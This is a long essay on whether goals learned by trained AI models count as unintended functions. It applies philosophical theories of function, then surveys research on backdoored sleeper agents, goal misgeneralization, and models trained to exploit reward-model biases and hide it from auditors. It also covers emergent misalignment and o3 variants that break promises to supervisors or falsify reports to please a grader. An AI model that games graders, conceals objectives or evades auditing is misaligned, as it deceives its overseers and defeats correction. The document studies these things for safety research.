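Someone who thinks that goals are functions can reply that completeness is a matter of degree for any list. Even the list for stall protection leaves some things unsettled, and somebody had to decide where it stopped. The phrase "any likely combination" requires engineers to judge what is likely. In its comments on the draft, Boeing asked the FAA to have the aircraft slow by three knots per second in one of the icing tests. The FAA kept the figure at two because it had used two for the earlier A321 on which the new aircraft's flight controls are based.

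Ryle himself gives a more awkward example. He says that when people call an object hard, they mean that it would resist being bent out of shape, make a sharp sound if struck, hurt anyone who bumped into it, make springy things bounce off it, and so on indefinitely. So a brick has an open-ended disposition, but no one would say it has a goal. The corridor agent, by contrast, does have a goal, at least on the dispositional account, which is to reach the coin, yet its entire repertoire fits in a table of 20 moves.

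The critic can answer the brick example by looking at what the entries on a list have in common. Alvarez discusses Ryle's formula for a man who boasts from vanity, which says that whenever he has a chance to make others admire or envy him, he does what he expects to have that effect. This formula is short, but applying it to a new situation requires working out what would produce admiration there. Likewise, applying "the drone does whatever gets the parcel to a van" requires working out what would get the parcel there. By contrast, an engineer can state the trigger for extra thrust as an angle without mentioning the thrust's purpose, and a physicist can explain a brick's hardness without mentioning any outcome the brick brings about. The corridor agent remains a borderline case because the table of moves specifies the same behaviour as a formula about coins.

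Even with this improvement, there is no sharp boundary between functions and goals. In a series of increasingly capable stall-protection systems, the first might limit the angle and add thrust. The next could also change the flap setting, another could choose a route around icy cloud, and a later one could work out which of its available actions would be most useful after a failure its designers never considered. Somewhere along the series, engineers would begin to predict the system better by asking what would prevent a stall than by consulting a list of its responses, but no single improvement would turn the function into a goal. Dennett's example of a gradually improved thermostat follows the same pattern.

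Ryle accepted that some boundaries are gradual, and Alvarez notes his remark that actions done from habit and actions done from a motive shade into one another. But the charge of a category mistake fails if the boundary is gradual. Adding libraries and laboratories to Christ Church would never turn it into the way Oxford's colleges fit together. If a function can become a goal through a series of improvements, the two do not differ in category in this sense. The critic is still right, as a practical matter, that tests drawn from a list become a poorer guide as the system's behaviour depends less on the list.

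### What Ryle thought about goals

Ryle treated many mental states as dispositions to behave, so his view doesn't help anyone arguing that goals can't be described in terms of behaviour. Speaks (2006), in *Ryle's behaviorist view of the mind*, quotes a passage in which Ryle says that to aspire to be something is to be prone to do, or to do and feel, certain things in certain sorts of situations, not to be going through some inner process at the time. Leaving feelings aside, a drone's goal of reaching vans would on this view consist in what the drone does and would do.

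Speaks also observes that Ryle's examples compare things of one kind with a construction out of them, as a university is a construction out of colleges. If a goal is a construction out of behaviours, it isn't one more behaviour, and the engineer who adds it to the list has made a mistake. But the visitor also wrongly thought that something remained to be found after the tour. Someone who knew what the drone would do in every possible street, and understood how it all fitted together, would have nothing left to discover about its goal. Supporters of the argument from mappings can accept all of this. They need only say that the unintended function is the whole pattern, not an extra item beside it.

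A common objection to Ryle's view of mental states is that no one can fully translate a statement about what someone wants into statements about what they would do. The list of conditions never ends, and some conditions mention the person's other mental states. The drone flies to a picture of a van on a billboard, for instance, only if it takes the picture for a van. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Ryle never offered such a translation. For him, "John knows French" is more like a ticket to make inferences, such as that John understands what he reads in *Le Monde*. The ticket remains good even if John cannot manage a sentence when he is drunk or in a panic. "The drone seeks vans" could likewise be a licence to predict deliveries, with exceptions that nobody has listed. That may be enough for a developer deciding what to test next, but it is looser than a requirement with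 stated pass criteria.

Alvarez also objects that a man may boast from vanity once without being vain. The motive explains that one boast, but it need not be a lasting trait of his. Alvarez takes up the philosopher A. R. White's suggestion that Ryle made a category mistake of his own by treating motives as the same general type of thing as habits and moods. On Alvarez's account, a motive is a familiar pattern that connects what someone wants, believes and does. Naming the motive explains the action by fitting it into that pattern.

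This is close to the answer that a goal explains many behaviours without itself being another behaviour. It also shows a gap in the working definition of an unintended goal, which requires a tendency across varied situations. A language model might pursue an outcome nobody wanted throughout one long conversation, adjusting its replies to each obstacle, and never do so again. Alvarez's account would allow an observer to explain those replies by a goal, although the model has no lasting tendency to pursue that outcome. If the conversation took place during a requirements-based test, the tester could record every unwanted reply as a failure, even if nobody worked out what the replies had in common.

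## Goals under philosophical theories of function

The dispute over categories was mostly about what a goal is and left "function" fairly loosely defined. Philosophers have argued for decades about what a function is, usually using hearts and kidneys as examples, and their theories give different answers about learned goals. The philosopher Garson, following Karen Neander, separates two senses of "function". In the minimal sense, a thing's functions are the activities its structure makes possible, such as the knee movement that a kneecap permits. In the proper sense, only some of a thing's effects are functions, the rest are side effects, and the thing can malfunction.

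Certification engineers seem to use "function" in both the proper and the minimal sense. A system's intended function is a proper function because the system can fail at it, but an unintended function can be anything outside the requirements. In the minimal sense, any goal that shows in behaviour is almost automatically a function, and the argument from mappings relies on roughly this point. The theories below all require more for something to be a function.

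### Contributing to a capacity

The causal-role theory, which Cummins (1975) presents in *Functional Analysis*, starts from how scientists explain what complicated things can do. An assembly line can make a product because each worker does a simple task and the tasks happen in a certain order. A worker does many things, but the worker's function on the line is whatever helps explain the line's ability to make the product. More generally, an item *x* has the function of doing φ in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of how *s* manages to do ψ, if *x* can do φ and the analysis adequately explains ψ partly by citing that ability.

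The heart therefore functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes. Its noise is a harder case because, as Cummins notes, one could also truthfully explain the throbbing sound of a mammal's circulation by the beating of its heart. He replies that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole capacity and different in type from it, so that the explanation depends largely on how the parts are organised. Explaining noise by noise does badly by all these criteria, but Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree.

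Under this theory, holding up spectacles can be a function of the nose, although nobody thinks that people have noses for this reason. One can explain how a short-sighted person reads a road sign by citing the lenses, the eyes, and the nose that keeps the lenses in place. Holding up spectacles is a function of the nose relative to that explanation.

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train an agent in the five-cell corridor, always with the coin in cell 5, and the agent learns to go right. Going right explains how it can reach the coin from any starting cell. Cummins holds that an activity of a whole system can have a function without being a function of that system. In his example of a cook following a recipe, the function of stirring may be to keep the mixture from sticking to the pot, but people don't call stirring a function of the cook. Likewise, going right has the function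 of getting the agent to the coin, but it isn't a function of the agent. It could become one inside a larger system. If a warehouse robot pushes boxes to the right-hand wall for another robot to stack, pushing them right is its function in the warehouse.

The delivery drone's goal can also be what needs explaining. Someone explaining how the drone gets parcels to vans in crowded streets would cite its detours and its pursuit of moving vans. Each of these behaviours has a function relative to the drone's capacity to reach vans, and these functions serve the goal. This fits the view that a goal unites many behaviours but is not itself one of them.

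Under the causal-role theory, function does not depend on history, so it does not matter here whether training resembles selection or design. The theory applies as readily to a trained network as to a hand-written program, provided that someone can produce the analysis.

The theory leaves too much to the analyst's choice. In *Biofunctions*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan points out that one could analyse a washing machine as a device for cleaning clothes, rattling the dishes in a cupboard or warming the room. Nothing in the machine determines which analysis is right, or which inputs and surroundings count. Defining a domain would settle the inputs and surroundings for the corridor agent, but the agent would still not have malfunctioned. If the domain includes only corridors with the coin in cell 5, going right contributes to success in all of them. If it includes all the corridors, the agent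 has no general capacity to reach the coin, so going right cannot explain such a capacity. Millikan offers clouds as a comparison. Their causal role in the water cycle is to produce rain, but a cloud that passes over without raining has not gone wrong. The theory can show how an unintended goal works, but it cannot classify the goal as a fault.

### What selection kept

Godfrey-Smith (1993) writes in *Functions* that a 1973 article by Larry Wright reoriented the whole debate. Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. On this view, pumping is a function of hearts, but supporting spectacles is not a function of noses, because it doesn't explain why noses are there. Cummins objected that Wright never explained the "because" in "hearts are there because they pump". He also thought this claim was false, since an animal's genes give it a heart regardless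 of what hearts do.

Later philosophers answered by defining a thing's function in terms of its history. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, argues that a trait's proper function is the effect that natural selection selected it for. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a broader definition that also covers words, tools and learned behaviour. Very roughly, on her definition, an item has the function *F* if it is a copy of earlier items that did *F* and it exists partly because they did.

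On this theory, pumping is the heart's function because it helped the ancestors of today's animals survive, while the noise was only a by-product. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. On Cummins's definition it does not, because an item must be able to perform its function. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that forms by pure accident, and accepts the historical theory's odd consequence that the double's heart has no function, however well it pumps.

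Garson drops the copying requirement. He holds that a trait's function is an activity that caused the trait to reproduce or persist better than others in a population, and he includes trial-and-error learning among the processes that can give traits functions. For example, an infant may find that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. If the piercing cry persists for that reason, it acquires the function of attracting him.

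The corridor agent's training looks much like this. Going right persisted because it earned reward, and it earned reward because it reached the coin. The function of going right is therefore to reach the coin, which is what the developers wanted. When the coin is in cell 1, going right fails to perform its function. Millikan allows that an item that isn't defective may still fail because the conditions that supported its ancestors' success are missing. For the agent, the missing condition is a coin at the right-hand end.

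This result depends on how the developers programmed the reward. Compare two rules:

- **Coin rule**: the agent receives 1 point when it touches the coin.
- **Cell rule**: the agent receives 1 point when it enters cell 5.

As in CoinRun, the rules give reward at the same moments during training, so with the same starting weights and random numbers they produce identical networks. Yet under the cell rule, the function of going right is to reach cell 5. When the coin is in cell 1, the network trained under that rule does exactly what training selected it to do, even though nobody wanted that. The term "unintended function" applies literally here, because the agent's behaviour has a function in the sense that allows for malfunction, and nobody intended that function.

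A supporter of Millikan's theory can find a further function in the same agent. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains how new things inherit functions from whatever produces them. Millikan's standard example is a chameleon's colour-changing mechanism, which has the function of matching the animal's colour to whatever it is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the mechanism acquires the function of producing green. A bee's dance can similarly have the function of sending other bees southeast, even if no earlier dance did so, because the mechanism that produces the dance has the function of directing bees to nectar.

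Developers use a training algorithm to produce agents that reach coins. If the algorithm works in roughly its usual way, the resulting agent inherits that purpose, whichever reward rule the developers wrote. Under the cell rule, the agent's behaviour then has one function from the reward and another from the developers. When the coin is in cell 1, the behaviour performs the function it gets from the reward but not the one it gets from the developers.

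Some hidden objectives would have no selected function. One example is the agent's objective of heading for an exit when it sees a password, if the password never appeared in training. Training never rewarded this behavior, so on this theory it is a by-product, like the noise the heart makes.

### Whether training is selection

One of Cummins's doubts about selection is weaker for trained models than for animals. He argued that natural selection can remove a bad genetic plan but cannot alter a plan. But training alters a network's weights in response to what the network did.

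There are also mathematical parallels. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) cites a result that a reinforcement-learning model approaches replicator dynamics when its steps become very small. In replicator dynamics, a type's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Let *p* be the probability that the agent goes right, and suppose that going right earns 1 and going left earns 0. The average payoff is then *p*, and the share of "right" changes at the rate

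d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*).

This is positive whenever *p* is between 0 and 1, so the agent goes right increasingly often, just as a fitter type becomes more common in a population.

*Direct From Darwin* (2026) draws the connection more widely. In evolutionary biology, Lande's equation gives the change in a population's average traits as

Δz̄ = *G* ∇ ln W̄,

where W̄ is average fitness and *G* describes heritable variation. The traits move in the direction that raises fitness, as an algorithm moves weights in the direction that raises a score. *Direct From Darwin* also derives gradient-based training methods from the Price equation, a very general description of evolutionary change.

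These parallels are weaker evidence than they look. *Direct From Darwin* itself calls the Price equation tautological, so the fact that it can describe training doesn't show that training is a source of functions. Garson discusses a beach where hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, though withstanding erosion isn't the function of their hardness. He therefore requires the persistence to occur "in a population", and Millikan requires selection over actual competitors.

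The corridor agent comes fairly close to meeting these requirements, because it tries moving both left and right, and the better-rewarded move becomes more common. Supervised learning is a more doubtful case, because the algorithm calculates how to nudge each weight in a single network and doesn't have to try out rival behaviours. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* treats weight patterns as competitors and says that training amplifies those that reduce error. This analogy may be useful, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why the patterns form a population and the rocks do not.

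Even if training does count as selection, an engineer cannot identify this kind of function from the finished model alone. The coin rule and the cell rule produce the same weights, so the engineer would also need the reward program and the training records to tell which function the network's behaviour has. A developer who kept these can identify the function, but knowing it does not help predict what the agent will do next, since the two networks will do the same thing in every corridor.

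### Plans for using an artefact

Engineers usually explain a tool's function by what people made it for or use it for. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed this idea into the ICE theory, named for its intentional, causal-role and evolutionist elements, and set it out in a 2010 book. In *Produced to Use*, they characterise artefacts as objects embedded in use plans. A use plan is a series of considered actions for reaching a goal. *Developing plans of use* describes engineering design as turning required goals into such plans.

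On the ICE theory, a person is justified in saying that an artefact has the function of doing φ if, roughly, these conditions hold:

- The person believes that the artefact can do φ when people use it according to the plan, and that this ability contributes to the plan's success.
- The person has good grounds for both beliefs.
- Whoever developed the plan chose the artefact for that ability and passed the plan on to others.

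Houkes and Vermaas designed the theory for technical artefacts, so it hardly covers a natural heart, which nobody chose for pumping. Extending it to bodies produces the reverse of the selection theory's results. A doctor's plan for detecting a faulty valve by listening relies on the heart's noise, and an optician's plan for wearing spectacles relies on the nose. Cummins similarly describes a stone that fell from a ruin onto a mosaic, where local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. He says its function is to tell the time, although nobody put it there to do so.

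On this theory, the corridor agent's function is to reach the coin, because its developers chose it for that. Nobody chose it for going right regardless of the coin, so that tendency is a side effect, like the washing machine's rattling. An ability becomes a function only when it has a place in somebody's plan, so "unintended function" is nearly a contradiction. It isn't quite one because people can have different plans. If an attacker secretly trains a model to leak passwords, leaking them is a function relative to the attacker's plan and an unwanted effect relative to the developers' plan. Similarly, if a user notices that the corridor agent always goes right and starts using it to find the right-hand wall, going right becomes a function relative to the user's plan.

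Training is probably close enough to design for this theory. Developers choose the data and the reward, decide which trained model to release, and tell people how to use it. That is enough to give the whole model a function, but not its individual weights, because nobody chose those for any purpose.

In a more damaging objection, Vaccari (2011) argues that the research programme behind the theory deals mainly with ascriptions and justified beliefs, and gives no persuasive account of what artefacts are. This matters for the corridor agent. After four successful tests, its developers might have good grounds for believing that it goes to the coin, and would then be justified in ascribing that function to it, even though their belief would be false in most corridors. The label "side effect" is also a poor guide to danger. A washing machine's rattling and the drone's pursuit of vans are both outside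 the plan, but only the drone finds its way round obstacles to produce its side effect.

The table applies the theories to an unintended goal, understood as a learned tendency such as going right.

| Theory | Is the tendency a function? | Does it have a function? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-role | Only if the agent is part of a larger system that depends on it | Yes, relative to a chosen capacity, such as reaching a coin in cell 5 |
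| Selection | No, but the outcome it brings about is one if that outcome earned the reward | Yes, to do whatever earned reward, if training counts as selection |
| Artefact | No, unless somebody's plan relies on it | No, it is a side effect |

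## Trained models under both descriptions

The theories of function disagree about the corridor agent even though anyone can inspect its reward rule, its weights and its every move, so more facts about that agent would not end the disagreement. Experiments on trained models can show something more practical, which is how well each description serves a person who has to predict a fault and repair it. Three questions help here:

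- Can someone write the fault down as a list of trigger conditions and outputs, as an engineer could for the display's debugging command?
- Does naming a goal predict behaviour that the list leaves out?
- Can developers remove the fault and keep the behaviour they wanted?

In most of these experiments, researchers create the fault on purpose, usually by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples). They call the result a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory animals. A planted objective may differ from one that arises unplanned, so results about either may not hold for the other.

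### A planted trigger

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to contain backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors stayed dormant in normal use and produced harmful behaviour when given a specific trigger, often an innocuous one. This closely resembles the cockpit display with its forgotten command. Whoever planted the backdoor can describe it in one line: if the trigger appears, behave harmfully, and otherwise answer normally. Attributing a goal to the model adds little to that description, as long as the training determined the harmful behaviour as well as the trigger.

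The backdoors survived standard safety training, although the line also makes the fault look as easy to remove as deleting everything before "otherwise". That training included supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of answers guide the reward; and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder for testers to see without removing it.

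A developer who kept the weights from before the backdoor has an easier method. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in models that answer medical questions. One model leans towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and another leans towards aggressive treatment when the patient is young. To check each bias, they compare case descriptions with and without the relevant detail about the patient, so the trigger condition and the output are both explicit. They then blend the biased network with the original:

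blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × biased weights

Setting *q* to 1 keeps the whole bias, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. Wang and colleagues use values in between to keep the bias while recovering general abilities that the fine-tuning damaged. A developer who wanted to remove the bias could set *q* to 0, but an auditor who receives only the finished model could not, because they don't have the original model to blend it with.

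### A coin that moves

The CoinRun agent tends to run past the coin when the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end of the level. This trigger condition is easy to state, but the outputs are harder to describe. A program generates each level with its own obstacles and enemies, so a list of the agent's jumps would need an entry for every screen. The only short way to describe the outputs is to say where the agent is heading.

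In training, the coin sat next to an end wall, so the agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment that distinguished the two by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which we would expect if it had learned to move right but not if it had learned to reach the wall.

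The system's internals suggested a different goal. Training used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An investigator who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

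"Move right" is a minimal goal, though the agent gets past obstacles to keep doing it. A better example from the same study is a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and found its way to the corner. Because mazes differ, no fixed sequence of turns describes this behaviour, but "reach the upper right corner" predicts it even in new mazes.

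The researchers also compared two explanations of movement in a small grid, one that assumed a target square and one that assumed fixed responses. The explanation with a target had a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that kept going to the target's old position, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and behaved randomly elsewhere. Naming a goal therefore helps explain only the first policy, although both fail at the task.

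Developers can prevent this kind of fault without losing the skill. CoinRun agents became much more likely to go for the coin when 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to make better use of rare examples. An adversary picks training levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that its reward falls far short of the best possible. In a similar cheese maze, where only 1% of the available levels distinguished the two goals, agents trained this way learned the intended one, while agents trained on randomly drawn levels did not.

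All of this is evidence about how to train a new agent. It does not show that anyone can remove only the tendency to run to the right from an agent that already has it. As with the drone's steering towards vans, removing the tendency might also remove the wanted behaviour.

### An objective planted and concealed

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic went further in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting something they deliberately described as an objective. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that usually score answers in place of human raters during RLHF, and to conceal that it was doing so.

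The errors were fictional. Reward models supposedly gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, however unsuitable, and gave health advice lower scores if it suggested seeing a doctor. There were 52 of these "biases". Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and describe three stages of training:

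1. The model trained on synthetic documents that described all 52 biases as research findings.
2. It then trained to exploit the biases in its answers. The researchers left five biases out of this stage so that they could test them later.
3. Finally, it trained to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

For the exploiting stage, the original study used fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning. The replication used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt, counted the biases each one exploited, and paired the answers that exploited the most with those that exploited the fewest. They then wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five used in this stage and five left out of it. After DPO, the model exploited both groups of biases more often.

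The five left-out biases are the best evidence for calling this an objective. A list of only the behaviours that training rewarded would omit them, but someone who knew what was in the documents would predict them from the description "it does whatever reward models prefer". However, when the researchers fine-tuned on high-scoring answers instead of using DPO, the model exploited the left-out biases less than it had before that stage, which weakens the evidence. They suspect that their filter let through some answers in which a left-out bias could have appeared but did not, and that the model learned from these to avoid the bias.

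A stricter test used biases that were not in the documents. The researchers put a news article in the prompt that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model that pursues reward-model scores should respond more to the first kind of article. In a version built on Anthropic's Haiku, the difference in response grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. So "exploits the biases it trained on documents about", which is close to being a list, may describe the Llama model as accurately as "pursues high scores".

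Most of the behavior this hidden objective produces is visible to users. Anyone who asks for an onion soup recipe can see the chocolate in it. But a user cannot see that the chocolate, the missing advice to call a doctor and the needless decimal places have a common explanation. An engineer could record each one as a separate unintended function, and the record could be accurate without helping the engineer predict the next entry.

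To test whether people could find the explanation, Anthropic gave the model to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. The methods in the original study included examining features inside the network and making the model write text in a role other than the assistant's. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when it continued a third-person passage about the assistant. Both methods failed almost completely on the Llama replication.

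AI auditors have since played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended on tools for examining the network and searching the training data. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers also used this game while developing them.

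The replication found some evidence inside the model that the behaviours have a common explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into separate features. One feature was active when the model mentioned a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also on the documents that described the biases. But the same feature responds to chemistry and machine learning in the original Llama model, and a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

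In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a removable set of weights that makes the replicated model review its own answers candidly. With these weights, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and correctly passed 95.3% of the clean ones. Without them, it never reported exploiting a bias. An ordinary Llama model flagged 46.1% of the same answers, so nearly half looked suspicious even to a model without the special training. In many reviews, the model named the particular fictional bias and described it as one the reward model favoured. This suggests that the model connects its odd habits with reward models. But its training documents also described the biases, so it may be matching its answers to those descriptions after writing them.

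Training against the visible signs did not remove the behavior. The last stage of training nearly eliminated the model's confessions, but the model went on exploiting the biases as often as before. The researchers wanted this result, but a developer who discovered a confession and trained the model not to repeat it could get the same result by accident.

### Newer auditing benchmarks

One planted objective is a small sample, and *AuditBench* provides 56 models. It plants each of 14 behaviours by training models on either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it. It then trains the models not to confess, using two methods. An AI investigator questions each model, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour.

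Some of these behaviours are easy to list as triggers and outputs. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, so its list has one trigger and one kind of output. The hard part with such a fault is finding the trigger. The investigator rarely found it by chatting with the model, but on one version it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts when it could have the model generate many user messages. The model kept writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

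Another model steers conversations so that users become emotionally attached to it. That description already names an outcome, and a list of the model's remarks would be long and not very informative. An auditor of this model needs the right interpretation more than another example. The investigators sometimes misread good evidence. For example, they saw reports that one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but concluded that it was flattering the user.

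With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Success rose to 58% with the best tool, which had another AI model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. The training used to plant the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, success was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods, which used documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which used demonstrations. *AuditBench* tests whether an investigator can name a known behaviour, but not whether that name predicts anything the researchers had not already planted.

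The planted behaviours also do not always appear when they should. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Seven models passed. For the other six, even the people who planted the behaviour had no reliable list of when it would appear.

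Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 19 models from a different collection and found that the logit lens, a tool that reads likely words from a network's intermediate activations, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A useful tool can therefore seem ineffective if careless planting has eroded a model's general knowledge.

Auditors do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a human working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

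*AuditBench* warns that fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a network, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. High success rates on planted faults are therefore weak evidence about unplanned ones. The low rates are more worrying if planted faults are easier to find, because unplanned ones would be even harder to detect.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

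Emergent misalignment is partly unplanned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to give insecure code to users who asked for programming help. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers had not intended this other behavior, and none of the fine-tuning examples covered those subjects.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Training on correct advice did not produce the effect. Reinforcement learning did, although it gave the model only a score for each wrong answer and no examples to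 copy.

A list of triggers and outputs is nearly useless here, because the bad answers share no topic with the training or with one another. They also appear only some of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 1,344 answers from each of three models to prompts outside their training subjects. The model trained on medical advice misbehaved in 26.8% of its answers, the one trained on finance in 34.5%, and the one trained on sports in 27.3%.

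It doesn't follow that the model has a goal. A goal needs an outcome, and a single nasty answer to a question about boredom achieves little. The answers look more like the work of a consistent character than steps towards one result. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four openly available models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Adjusting a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal.

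Like a goal, a persona unites many behaviours and predicts new ones, but it predicts how a model will act rather than what outcome it will pursue. The persona may also be less coherent than it sounds. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems.

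Other researchers question how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls it brittle and traces some of the results to surface properties of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about why the generalisation is so broad. Different laboratories have repeatedly found the effect, so it is hard to dismiss altogether, but their findings don't show that one stable thing inside the model causes it.

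Whether developers can remove the fault depends on how they check. Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it. *An Emergent Mirage* also describes recovery that seemed almost immediate, but its researchers found that the lengths of the answers in their data explained most of the apparent recovery. After they evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

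Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, under 0.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only a fifth of the mixture. Models trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 harmless examples also misbehaved when the prompt was related to code.

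In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The attempted fix had turned a broad fault into one with a trigger, similar to a backdoor but with a trigger that nobody chose.

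Such triggers can be hard to guess. In inoculation prompting, developers add a statement to the training prompts that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model won't extend it to other situations. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misbehaviour on the ordinary questions, but that statements of a similar form could bring it back, even ones with the opposite meaning. An engineer listing the triggers would probably not think of an instruction to behave well.

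In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned its narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. This doesn't prove that the narrow and broad behaviour are inseparable, since they tried only some of the possible schedules for one task.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

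The clearest evidence for an unplanned goal comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's work. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader acts identically to one that follows the developers, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

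The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of it and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a feature *f*, such as single quotation marks in code, and OpenAI's leadership preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed this. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, never how an AI model behaved, so the model could not simply imitate them. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured *R*, the rate at which each used the feature:

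gap = logit *R*(grader wants *f*, leadership doesn't) − logit *R*(leadership wants *f*, grader doesn't)

Here logit *R* is the logarithm of the odds, *R*/(1 − *R*), so a large change in the odds is visible even when rates are near 0% or 100%. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

The experiment needed two opposed preferences because an earlier version with only one had failed. A model that had learned only that the grader liked single quotation marks might infer that users and developers liked them too, and use them for that reason.

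In the most striking test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. In the formula's units, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early version to about 4.2 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

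The same thing happened with harmless style choices. The researchers averaged three features of code over 14 sets of tasks and four stages of training. The gaps favouring the grader over users, leadership or an invented European law grew during training. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

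A list of inputs and outputs doesn't explain why the two copies of the late model behave differently. Given the same prompt, one usually breaks its promise and the other usually keeps it. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so the copies are two different mappings, each with its own list, but nothing in one list would help an engineer predict the other. From the description "It does what it believes the grader rewards", an engineer could predict both, as well as which quotation marks the model will use.

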